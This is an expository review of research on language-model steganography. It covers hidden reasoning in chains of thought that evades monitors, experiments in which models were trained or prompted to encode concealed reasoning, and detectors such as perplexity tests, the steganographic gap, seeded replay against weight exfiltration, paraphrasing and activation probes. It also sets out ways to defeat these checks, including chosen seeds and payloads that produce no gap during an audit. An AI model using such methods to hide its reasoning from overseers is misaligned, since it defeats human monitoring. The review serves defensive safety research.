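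Shportko had reported a larger effect in an earlier blog post, *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* (2025). In roughly 50-word descriptions of nature, the first letters of the words spelled "meet me at midnight". In a sample of 34, the mean score was 1.65 with the message and 0.58 without it. Having to start a word with a particular letter often rules out all the likely words, so this scheme is easy to detect.

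### Schemes that perplexity can expose

Perplexity can detect only schemes that change the average surprisal, up or down. The coin-toss code for the weather model is a Huffman code, which gives more probable tokens shorter bit strings. It preserves the distribution only because every probability in that model is a power of one half. If "the" has a probability of 0.9 and "a" has 0.1, the code must give each word one bit, so an encrypted payload makes each appear half the time. The average surprisal then rises from 0.47 to 1.74 bits.

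In practice, Huffman schemes can make a text more probable, because they often discard the less probable tokens before encoding the message. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models on three kinds of text and compared the average perplexity of natural text with that of three steganographic schemes.

| Text | Natural | Huffman coding | Arithmetic coding | ADG |
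|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 254 | 110 | 242 | 249 |
| Film | 254 | 119 | 262 | 256 |
| Tweets | 946 | 635 | 1,016 | 1,100 |

An observer looking only for unusually high perplexity would miss the Huffman texts, because their perplexity was far below normal. Arithmetic coding and ADG stay closer to the model's distribution. Their texts had slightly lower perplexity than natural text for news, and higher perplexity for film and tweets.

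*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) describes a scheme that usually lowers a text's probability. The hidden text determines how often the scheme uses the model's most probable token, however probable that token is. After "Gaius Julius", for example, Llama 3 8B gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%, but the scheme might use the most probable token only about 40% of the time. The resulting texts were less probable on average than the texts they hid, but their probabilities were still within the range of 1,000 real Reddit posts of the same length, so perplexity alone would not reliably identify an individual text as one of them.

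Even a clear shift in perplexity may have an innocent cause. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) studied models that an attacker has fine-tuned, or trained further, to leak secrets from their prompts. They argue that small shifts in perplexity or KL divergence are uninformative because any fine-tuning causes them, so they look for evidence in the models' internal activations instead. In their tests, which hid one bit per token, the increases stayed within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning.

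Westphal and colleagues also argue that much larger payloads could go undetected. In one example, they calculate that hiding 10 bits per token requires a KL divergence of only about 0.04 bits per token. But this figure measures how far the model's predictions must shift to make the required token the most likely one, not how surprising the resulting texts are. Texts that carry 10 bits per token must have at least that much entropy, so their average surprisal under any base model would be at least 10 bits per token. Ordinary samples from Llama-2-7b average about 3.5, so a likelihood test would easily detect such texts. Fine-tuning can hide a payload only if the payload is no larger than the surprisal expected of an innocently fine-tuned model.

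## Chains of thought

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes to work through a problem before answering. Developers read these texts, often with a second model as a monitor, to catch unwanted plans. Monitoring fails if the model encodes part of its reasoning in text that seems to be about something else. One could look for such text by measuring its probability under a base model, since a sentence that serves two purposes seems likely to need unusual words. Training that penalises a model for the content of its chain of thought might also produce strange wording.

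The theorems on distribution-preserving selection show that hidden reasoning need not leave any such trace. But they assume an encoder that follows a precise procedure, and a model with hidden reasoning would have to carry out that procedure itself.

### What hidden reasoning requires

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) studies this with a shell game. A ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges the cups, and the model must name the cup that hides the ball. A model can work out the answer internally if there are only a few moves, but a standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that it must write down intermediate positions when the series is long. A model that hides its reasoning would record each position in the wording of a text on another subject, then read it back before working out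 the next one.

The text needs spare entropy to hold these records. Recording one of five equally likely positions takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits. Each move would therefore need at least about eight tokens at 0.30 bits per token, the entropy measured for one reasoning model's answers to science questions.

The model also needs a key or a convention, which training would have to store in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the model would use the same key for every text. If a developer runs one problem a hundred times, the ball's positions are the same in every run, so a fixed convention would produce the same choices of wording, like Alice's ten identical announcements. The model could avoid this by varying the code from text to text. The main watermark of Christ and colleagues does this by deriving secret numbers from the opening of each response, but ordinary software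 computes those numbers. The model would have to compute something like a pseudorandom function internally, and none of the experiments below required a model to do that.

The model has to do all this while it writes. It produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers. Schulz and colleagues suggest that in hidden reasoning, one pass may have to decode the previous value, compute the next one, encode it and continue the visible text.

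Finally, something has to read the hidden content and use it. If the texts with hidden reasoning follow the base model's distribution for each problem, a reader that cannot decode them answers correctly exactly as often as it would with the base model's texts. A stronger reader that cannot decode them either may do better, but it would do equally well with the base model's texts.

The result does not cover a reader with the key, whose answers depend jointly on the key and the text. A developer could test for this by replacing a model's chains of thought with base-model chains for the same problems. If the two sets of chains have the same distribution but the model's accuracy falls, the model must have been decoding something in its own chains.

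### Strange wording without concealment

Reinforcement learning often changes how a model writes without hiding anything. In the usual method for reasoning models, the training program checks only the final answer, so the reward does not depend on the wording of the chain of thought. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study the resulting language drift. They define it as the KL divergence of the model's output from human language, averaged over prompts:

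drift = average over x of Σ P(z, y | x) ln(P(z, y | x)/π(z, y | x)),

where y is the answer, P is the distribution of human language and π is the model's distribution. They prove that drift can grow without limit during this kind of reinforcement learning while the reward never falls (Theorem 1). In fine-tuning on example texts, by contrast, drift has a finite upper bound, because the model must keep giving those examples a reasonable probability (Theorem 2).

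Text can drift without limit and still be legible and probable. If the toy weather model stands for human language, the sampler that always outputs "fine" has infinite drift because it never produces the other three words, but its output is more probable than an ordinary sample.

The same caution applies to Theorem 3, which shows that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. In the proof, the highest-scoring model always gives the most likely answer, which makes the drift infinite whatever the chain of thought looks like. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that if people usually fail at a task, a model that reaches right answers after human-like reasoning must be using the words differently. This is plausible for some tasks, but the theorem does not prove that readable reasoning lowers accuracy.

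Their experiments bear more directly on false alarms. On tasks the base model could not do, reinforcement learning caused more drift than fine-tuning did. Training runs that began with the same model and data also developed different ways of writing. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Its developers found that penalising the mixture made the text more readable but reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller also cite a study in which removing illegible passages from frontier models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. Strange text can therefore be useful to a model even when nobody has trained it to conceal anything.

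Perplexity under the base model does not track these changes well. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning left the base model's perplexity on chains of thought largely unchanged, whereas distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, and fine-tuning on examples both raised it markedly. An alarm for high perplexity would therefore often flag a model that had only learned from reasoning produced by another source. This is compatible with Theorem 2, since finite drift can still be large.

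### Encoding a message and reasoning at the same time

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether models could hide their reasoning when told how. Each model had to answer an everyday question while secretly solving a problem, encoding its working in the first letters of its sentences. The problems were arithmetic, sums of long chains of numbers, equations and mazes. For each model, Karpov selected problems that the model solved with visible reasoning but not when it had to answer at once.

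A trial counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, a monitor model detected nothing, and the tested model failed on the same problem in two comparison runs, one where it answered directly and one where it first wrote 400 full stops. The full stops give a model extra computing steps but no place to record results. Across 18 combinations of model and problem type, with 50 trials each, the success rate never exceeded 11% and was usually zero. For Claude Opus 4.6, there were 128 cases where full stops worked and hidden reasoning did not, and none where the reverse was true.

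Encoding alone was much easier. When the prompt specified a sequence of numbers to hide, Claude Opus 4.5 got 92% of the numbers right in sequences with four digits in total. It also encoded every sequence of eight single-digit numbers correctly, but its accuracy fell to 12% with 50 digits. For the three models where Karpov reports detection results, the monitor missed at least 88% of the encoded texts. The monitor was a language model that read the text, so a likelihood test might have done better. An earlier blog post, also titled *NEST*, attributes the difference between the two tasks to the fact that reasoning requires encoding and decoding at once, while sending a message requires only one of them.

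Karpov used only prompts, so training might still produce the missing ability. Schulz and colleagues also used reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. They compared hidden reasoning with two simpler skills: hiding values that the prompt supplies, and reasoning in a code without trying to conceal it. The models wrote in their ordinary output, with private reasoning switched off.

Prompting gave the same result as in Karpov's study. Models had to hide a running computation in their answers to ordinary user questions. They encoded the first few values correctly but did no better than chance on the later ones. They had probably computed the early values internally and copied them into the text. No model's hidden reasoning improved its accuracy on the shell game.

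In the main fine-tuning test, models had to keep a running sum modulo 3 and hide it in the formatting of their answers to mathematics questions. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to encode 95% of the values correctly. Guessing would get 33% right.

| Model | Hiding supplied values | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
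| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not reached after 10,000 (39% correct) |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not reached after 21,000 (52% correct) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not reached after 2,000 (36% correct) |

Models learned to reason in an obvious code in at most 200 steps. In this test and a similar one with the shell game, when models learned hidden reasoning at all, they took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they took to learn to hide supplied values.

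One kind of visible task made hidden reasoning easy. In a packing problem, the model tries several selections of weighted items and keeps the best. The choice of which selections to try is largely arbitrary, so the model can use them to encode binary numbers without disturbing the visible task. With prompting alone, GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden binary state through 24 steps and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% without any reasoning. The other eight models failed. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned a nine-step version perfectly in about twenty training steps. The larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B learned it by training step 30 even when the reward depended only on the final answer, although the prompt still described the code.

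Schulz and colleagues changed one hidden value partway through to check whether models used what they had written. Some trained models carried the error forward, and others produced values that fitted neither version. None recovered the correct sequence, except in the first three or four positions. This is good evidence that the models were reading their own hidden text, though the altered text was also unlike anything they had seen in training.

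These results probably overstate the danger in one respect, because the researchers told the models to hide their reasoning and usually supplied the code. But the results may also understate it, because the researchers trained mostly small and medium-sized models and tested the frontier models, in July 2026, only with prompts. Within each method, the more capable model was the one that succeeded at the packing problem. Agents also make many arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in a program, which could serve the same purpose as the selections of items.

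None of this shows that a model can reason while preserving the base model's distribution. Schulz and colleagues measured how suspicious the texts looked to a monitor model, not whether their distribution had changed. The packing code also has no secret key, so anyone who guessed the convention could read the hidden values.

### Separating the sender from the receiver

When hidden communication fails, either the sender failed to encode the message or the receiver failed to read it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, tested for these failures separately. Three models each wrote 2,400 texts meant to hide a short phrase under one of six rules, then tried to read the phrases back from their own texts. A program independently checked whether any of a fixed set of methods could recover the phrase from each text.

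In 168 texts, the program found the phrase but the model did not. Counting these as failures to encode would underestimate how often the senders succeeded. The program also found phrases in 706 texts through patterns that the rules had not prescribed. For example, when the rule called only for binary code, some texts used words with an even number of letters for 0 and words with an odd number for 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 675 of these 706 texts. The researchers added some of the program's methods after looking at the texts, but the methods found no matches in 1,500 checks against unrelated phrases.

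The receivers varied widely in how many phrases they recovered. From the same 158 texts based on word length, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Gemini had written 153 of these texts, which may have helped it. The other two mainly had trouble extracting the symbols. In a separate set of 72 texts, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 16 phrases unaided and all 72 when the researchers supplied the correct symbols. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 5 to 56.

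A receiver that recovers a hidden message may have guessed part of it. Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden phrase in 58 texts. Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 cases and the changed one in only 4, apparently because it corrected the phrase to something more sensible. Such correction helps with English phrases but would help little with intermediate results in a calculation, where any digit is as plausible as another.

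The study concerns messages rather than hidden reasoning. Its models could reason privately before writing or decoding a message, whereas a model that hides its reasoning must read its own code as it writes. Models with access to tools have already implemented published steganographic schemes. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) conclude that the main remaining barrier is getting separate agents to agree on a scheme and key. Agreement is less of a problem for a model reading its own chain of thought, because the writer and the reader have the same weights.

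### The missing reference distribution

A likelihood test also needs a standard of what is normal, and Anwar and colleagues point out that nobody has one for chains of thought. Using the model itself as the standard does not help much. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared the perplexity of reasoning about 120 programming problems under seven models. Five of the seven gave their own reasoning a higher average perplexity than other models' reasoning. This can happen because reasoning from a model with less varied output can easily have a lower perplexity. A text's perplexity under a model therefore does not show whether the text is that model's normal reasoning.

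### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues instead turn their comparison between a suspected receiver and a trusted agent, which they call the sentinel, into a number. For chains of thought, the receiver is the same model that wrote the text. An auditor gives both models a task with known answers. Each does the task with and without the chain of thought, and must answer immediately. The steganographic gap is

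gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain,

where a gain is the increase in the best accuracy, or other score, that the reader can achieve when it sees the text. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's gain / receiver's gain).

Suppose the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 40% to 90% and the sentinel's from 40% to 65%. The gap is 25 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.5, so the sentinel's accuracy improves only half as much as the receiver's.

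The older definition of security is a special case. Suppose the task is to tell whether a text contains a hidden message, and half of the texts do. If the receiver can always tell and the sentinel has unlimited computing power, the normalised gap is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. The normalised gap is 0.9 for Cachin's scheme with groups of probability 0.6 and 0.4, where that distance is 0.1, and 1 for a perfectly secure scheme.

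The experiments mostly used codes that are easy to see. In one, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solved problems and then served as both receiver and sentinel. The sentinel's copy of the reasoning had some words in Rot13, which moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet. The normalised gap rose from 0 with no coded words to 1 with every word coded. This mainly confirms that the measure works as intended, since the researchers themselves created the difference between the readers.

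A more realistic test used reinforcement learning to make models track a series of coin flips in code words. One model used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also use "East" and "West". The normalised gap between the model with four code words and a sentinel that had learned none was 0.92. It fell to 0.29 when the sentinel knew "Sun" and "Moon". The gap between the model with two code words and the sentinel that knew none was 0.70. The sentinel lacked two code words in both of the last two comparisons, so the gap depends on what a reader can work out as well as on how many words it lacks. Giving sentinels more time to reason also reduced the gap, and they worked out what the code words meant more often.

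Anwar and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The task was to recover a secret that the model had referred to in its reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. The gap was smaller with another version of GPT-4.1 as the sentinel than with a version of GPT-5, possibly because related models write and read in similar ways.

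The measure can also show that a suspicious-looking code is readable without special training. In a test with loan applications, a model learned to write its summaries in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, because nationality determined the correct decision. An untrained sentinel predicted the decision from the summary as well as the trained model did, with about 88% accuracy. There was no positive gap because any capable reader could pick up the tone.

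None of these experiments used text that preserved a base model's distribution. The gap should still detect hidden reasoning in such text, because the reasoning is useful to the model only if it improves the model's answers. This expectation rests on the definition and the proof for the special case, not on experiments.

### What the gap assumes

An auditor can easily replay a chain of thought and observe its effect, as the method requires. It is harder to find the best that the sentinel and the receiver can each do. An auditor who underestimates the sentinel will mistake innocent text for coded text, and one who underestimates the receiver will miss coded text.

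This happened in one experiment, where models wrote loan summaries that signalled nationality through headings in capital or small letters. The receiver was right every time and the sentinel only 48% of the time, well below the roughly 70% achievable from the financial details alone. When the sentinel first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, so about a third of the original gap came from the unfamiliar style rather than the code.

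The receiver might also do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that ignoring its own reasoning altogether would look suspicious, so the receiver would have to match the sentinel's performance. The auditor can make this harder by using several sentinels and not revealing which ones.

The choice of task matters just as much. Rot13 leaves numerals unchanged, so coded mathematical reasoning helped the sentinel almost as much as the original did, and the gap for answers was near zero. The gap was large when the task was to find remarks about being in a test, because those remarks depend on words, which Rot13 does change. More generally, Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, a text can carry a payload that produces no gap on any of them. A watermark that identifies the model's operator is one example, because it doesn't help anyone solve a problem.

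A payload can concern the task being tested and still produce no gap. Suppose the hidden bit is the correct answer XORed with another bit that the model will see only once it is in use. During the audit, the hidden bit is random even to a receiver who can decode it, so it helps neither reader. Once the other bit arrives, the receiver can compute the answer. The auditor would find a gap only by including that later information in the test, which is difficult when the agent can browse the web.

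## Detectors that see more than the text

The theorems on distribution-preserving selection apply to an observer who has only the prompts, the texts and the base model's probabilities. This observer does not know the random numbers used to generate each text, does not alter the texts before they reach the receiver, and cannot look inside the model. An observer who lacks even one of these limits may be able to expose or destroy a payload that no likelihood test could find, without the computing time needed to search for the key.

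### Fixing the random numbers

A distribution-preserving sender lets the payload influence choices that would otherwise depend only on random numbers. Ordinary software derives those numbers from a seed, so an observer who knows the seed can work out which token that software would have chosen.

Suppose the toy weather model assigns "fine" the segment from 0 to 0.5, "cold" the segment from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other two words the rest. If the seed gives the number 0.3, honest software writes "fine". A sender whose payload requires "wet" has to write that instead, although "wet" is an ordinary word for this model. The sender's guarantee covers only the distribution of texts averaged over the random numbers, so a particular text may not match the numbers that should have produced it.

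*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the theft of model weights. It considers an attacker who has taken over a server running a language model and hides the model's weights in its responses to users. A gateway outside the attacker's control logs every prompt, response and seed, and a separate trusted server rechecks a random sample. If 1% of responses contain hidden weights, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

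The trusted server can check a logged response without generating it again. It runs the response through the model in a single pass to get the probabilities at every position, then applies the seed. This is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generation. It also keeps one mismatch from causing others, because the trusted server checks each token given the logged tokens before it.

### Floating-point noise

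Honest software does not always reproduce its own output. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *LLM-42* (2026), which describes a system for making model output repeatable, identifies this as the underlying cause. The order of addition can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. If the random number falls very close to the boundary between two segments, the resulting tiny change in the probabilities changes the token.

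*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) developed the same verification method to check companies that run open models for others. *DiFR* and *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service with repeatable output, also measured how closely replays match.

| Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rinberg and colleagues | 1,000 responses from OpenAI's 4o-mini with one prompt and seed | About 95% of points had a single continuation, and most others had two |
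| Rinberg and colleagues | The same test with Llama 3.1 8B on a local server | 99.8% had a single continuation |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Open models checked by a separate verifier | Over 98% of tokens matched |
| *EigenAI* | 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU | Every run matched exactly |

### Scoring a token against its seed

The verifier has to distinguish rounding noise from a deliberate choice. Rinberg and colleagues score each token by the probability that honest software would have produced it from the given seed, allowing for noise. For software that picks the token whose segment contains a random number u, they replace u with a narrow bell curve of width σ and measure how much of the curve lies within the token's segment, from a to b:

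score = Φ((b − u)/σ) − Φ((a − u)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.001 and u = 0.4995, "fine" scores 0.69 and "cold" scores 0.31, so either could be honest. The score for "wet" is practically zero, because its segment starts 250 widths away.

The experiments used a different sampling method, common in large deployments. The software gives each token a raw score based on its probability, adds a random number derived from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier recomputes these totals. The original server could have picked a token whose recomputed total is just below the highest, but it almost certainly did not pick one whose total is far below.

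Karvonen and colleagues tested a server that ran the right model with the wrong seed. Its texts were ordinary samples from the model, so their average surprisal should not reveal the wrong seed. For two models with 8 billion parameters, replay reliably detected it within 100 to 500 tokens. A larger model took up to a few thousand tokens when the verifier had to allow for different types of GPU. They also ran a lower-precision copy of a model and adjusted its sampling temperature until its average surprisal matched the original's. The surprisal test then did little better than chance, while replay still detected the change.

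### How much can still leak

If the verifier would accept k different tokens at some position, the sender can convey at most log₂ k bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. Adding up these limits across all positions gives a bound on the total number of bits the sender can convey with any encoding method.

Rinberg and colleagues measured the bound on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chats. On the largest model, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score. They therefore added a second check, which flags a low-scoring token only if it is also outside the model's top few candidates (eight in the main results). With this check, the largest model's bound fell below 0.5% of the maximum. They calculated that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take over 200 days instead of one.

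The maximum in this comparison, about 16 bits per token, assumes an attacker who can send any token at any time. Such text would be gibberish, and a likelihood test would catch it immediately. A sender who already preserves the distribution is a more relevant comparison. Pang and Bai's method carried between 0.66 and 1.88 bits per token on chat models, while the bound under replay is 0.5% of 16 bits, or 0.08 bits per token. Replay would therefore reduce such a sender's payload by a factor of roughly 8 to 24, or more if the sender can't reach the bound. That would seriously hinder stealing a terabyte, but a 128-bit key could still fit into 1,600 tokens.

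The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's introduction gives it as 0.01% of tokens, but the abstract gives only an upper bound of 1%. About 5% of honest 500-token responses would contain a false alarm at a rate of 0.01%, and nearly all would at 1%.

Rinberg and colleagues also prove limits on leakage. Suppose the verifier accepts a response of L tokens only if its probability, given the seed, is at least 2^(−Lτ), where τ is a chosen threshold. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(Lτ) responses can qualify, and the sender can convey at most Lτ bits, even if the receiver knows the seed (Theorem 5.1). The theorem also bounds the false-alarm rate, but that bound is informative only when τ is greater than the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. At such a threshold, the leakage bound does not restrict the sender, so the false-alarm rate has to be measured.

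The limit is tighter if the receiver doesn't know the seed. Suppose a random 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow only one. If each random number also depends on the preceding tokens, and the sender has time to try only a limited number of continuations, the limit is just over 0.02 bits per token, or about 20 bits in 1,000 tokens (Theorem 5.3). Rinberg and colleagues call this a simplified model and warn that an attacker might find prompts with more positions that allow more than one token.

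Eliminating the noise would close this channel, since each seed would then allow only one response. *LLM-42* does this by recomputing tokens in a fixed order before releasing them. Fixing the order of every computation from the start is simpler, but it gives up much of the parallel processing that makes GPUs fast. In *EigenAI*'s tests, the raw scores still differed by about one part in ten million between two types of GPU, so the verifier needs the same type of GPU.

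### Payloads that replay would miss

Replay fails if the sender can choose the seed. The sender could generate responses from about 1,024 seeds, pick one that hashes to the intended 10-bit payload, and log its seed. The verifier would then reproduce that response exactly and find nothing wrong. Pang and Bai's method also encodes its payload in the choice of seed. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source of seeds and a limit on retries.

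Replay also fails if the model produces the hidden message. Rerunning the same weights with the same seed gives the same text, including the message, and the paper excludes this case. A model that has learned to hide its reasoning would therefore pass every check. Replay also can't detect messages sent by other routes, such as the timing of responses. Outsiders can rarely use it, because it requires the weights, the sampling code and the seed.

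### Rewriting the text

Paraphrasing can destroy a hidden message even if no one has detected it. It breaks the assumption that the text reaches the receiver unaltered, and it works whether a sampler or the model itself encoded the message, if the message depends on the wording.

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested this defence against six ways of hiding messages, including two based on watermarks. GPT-3.5 rewrote the answers, keeping only what was relevant to the question. Almost every method could then convey less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A kilobyte is roughly 200 tokens, which could carry about 130 bits at Pang and Bai's lowest rate. Recording one position of the ball in the shell game takes 2.32 bits, so a kilobyte of rewritten text could record about one position. Roger and Greenblatt measured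 only these six methods, and better ones might convey more.

The paraphraser has to be too weak to decode the hidden message, or it might preserve the message. But a weak paraphraser can't always identify which details matter. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number in a cryptographic program. The paraphraser may flag the choice of number as a possible message but be unable to produce another prime. It may also be unable to determine whether two function calls can be swapped safely. Paraphrasing had little effect on the quality of mathematical answers, but on general instructions it reduced by 8% the rate at which a judge model chose the answers over a reference.

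Most distribution-preserving methods lose the message after even small edits. Pseudorandom codes survive more editing, but their guarantees do not cover a thorough paraphrase, which can change most of the words and their order. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) presents two schemes designed to withstand paraphrasing and reports that the receiver can still recover the message.

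A paraphrase that preserves meaning cannot remove information carried by that meaning. Anwar and colleagues instructed a paraphraser to treat every choice of wording, punctuation and layout as a possible hiding place, but to keep every fact, nuance and expression of doubt. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that messages carried by the content of reasoning largely survived a standard paraphrase, although a paraphrase targeted at such messages removed much of the information.

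Paraphrasing a text also doesn't show whether it contained a message. To find out, an auditor has to check whether the model performs worse after reading the paraphrase than after reading the original, a comparison similar to the steganographic gap. Roger and Greenblatt cite earlier experiments in which rewording chains of thought barely changed accuracy, and conclude that the models of the time were probably not hiding reasoning in their wording.

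### Asking for one token at a time

The token-by-token attack of Christ and colleagues prevents an undetectable watermark from forming, because it violates the assumption that the marking program produces the whole text in one run.

The proof (Theorem 11) starts from the fact that an undetectable watermark can change the next token's probabilities only negligibly after any opening text. A one-percentage-point difference, for example, would be detectable after a few tens of thousands of repeated requests.

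The difference over a whole text is at most the sum of these differences. If each is below one in a trillion, an 8,000-token text assembled this way differs from unmarked text by less than one in 100 million in total variation distance. A sound watermark's detector almost never flags unmarked text, so it almost never flags the assembled text either.

Codes that survive edits offer no protection, because the user doesn't edit anything. Each request starts a new codeword and stops after one token, so the assembled text contains the beginnings of thousands of unrelated codewords. Together, these satisfy no more parity checks than random bits would.

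At GPT-4's 2023 prices, nearly all of the $960 cost of an 8,000-token response would have come from resending the text so far with each request, about 32 million tokens in total. The cost grows with the square of the length, so a 1,000-token response would have cost about $15. Paraphrasing is much cheaper. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that having GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4's answers would add about 5% to the price. But paraphrasing can lower the quality of an answer, and some payloads survive it, whereas the token-by-token method provably removes the mark and gives the user an ordinary sample from the model.

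The theorem assumes that the user can specify how each response begins and that the program handles each request independently. A program that remembered earlier requests could recognise the growing text and continue the same codeword. The method also does not work against a model that has itself learned to hide messages. Such a model already chooses each token from the text so far, so separate requests give the same result as one long run.

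### Looking inside the model

When the model itself encodes the message, its activations may reveal the message even if its texts don't. Activations are the numbers that a model computes in each layer while processing text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from them. With a probe, the assumption that the detector sees only the text and its probabilities no longer holds.

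Westphal and colleagues tested probes on models fine-tuned to leak secrets from their prompts. They generated 1,000 responses, each with a different known secret, and trained probes to predict the hidden bits from the activations. The prompts differed in style from those used in fine-tuning. In the earlier layers, the fine-tuned models generally resembled the base models. At the final layer, the probes predicted between 95% and 100% of the bits correctly for most encodings, compared with about 60% for the base models. Overall, they report accuracy up to 33% higher in fine-tuned models than in base models. The comparison is essential because the secret is also in the base model's prompt, and the model may represent some of it internally without leaking it.

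To predict individual bits, the defender has to know how the model encodes secrets. Westphal and colleagues also trained probes to recover a numerical representation of the secret, which does not require knowing the encoding. These probes also recovered more of the secret from the fine-tuned models, though the difference was smaller.

A model trained only to leak secrets might be unusually easy to detect, so the researchers repeated the test on models also trained on ordinary instructions. Bit accuracy was still at least 96% in 15 of 16 cases. In a harder test, they scrambled the payload so that nobody could recover the secret from the output. The bit probes then found a clear difference in only three of eight cases, but the probes for the secret itself still worked in most of the eight.

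These results show that a model can leave traces in its activations of a message that is hard to read from its texts. But the fine-tuned models did not preserve the base model's distribution, so the experiments don't show how well probes would work on a model that did. The defender also needs access to the activations, a clean base model for comparison, and known secrets to train the probes on. A defender who did not know what kind of information the model was hiding would have trouble choosing what the probes should predict. Westphal and colleagues add that future training methods might produce models that evade linear probes.

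Probes reveal nothing if the key is in the sampling software and the model is unchanged, because the activations depend only on the weights and the text. A given text produces the same activations whether the software chose its words at random or to carry a payload. Karvonen and colleagues point out a similar weakness in verification methods that compare activations without checking the seed. A dishonest server operator could produce any text, run it through the correct model afterwards, and pass the check.
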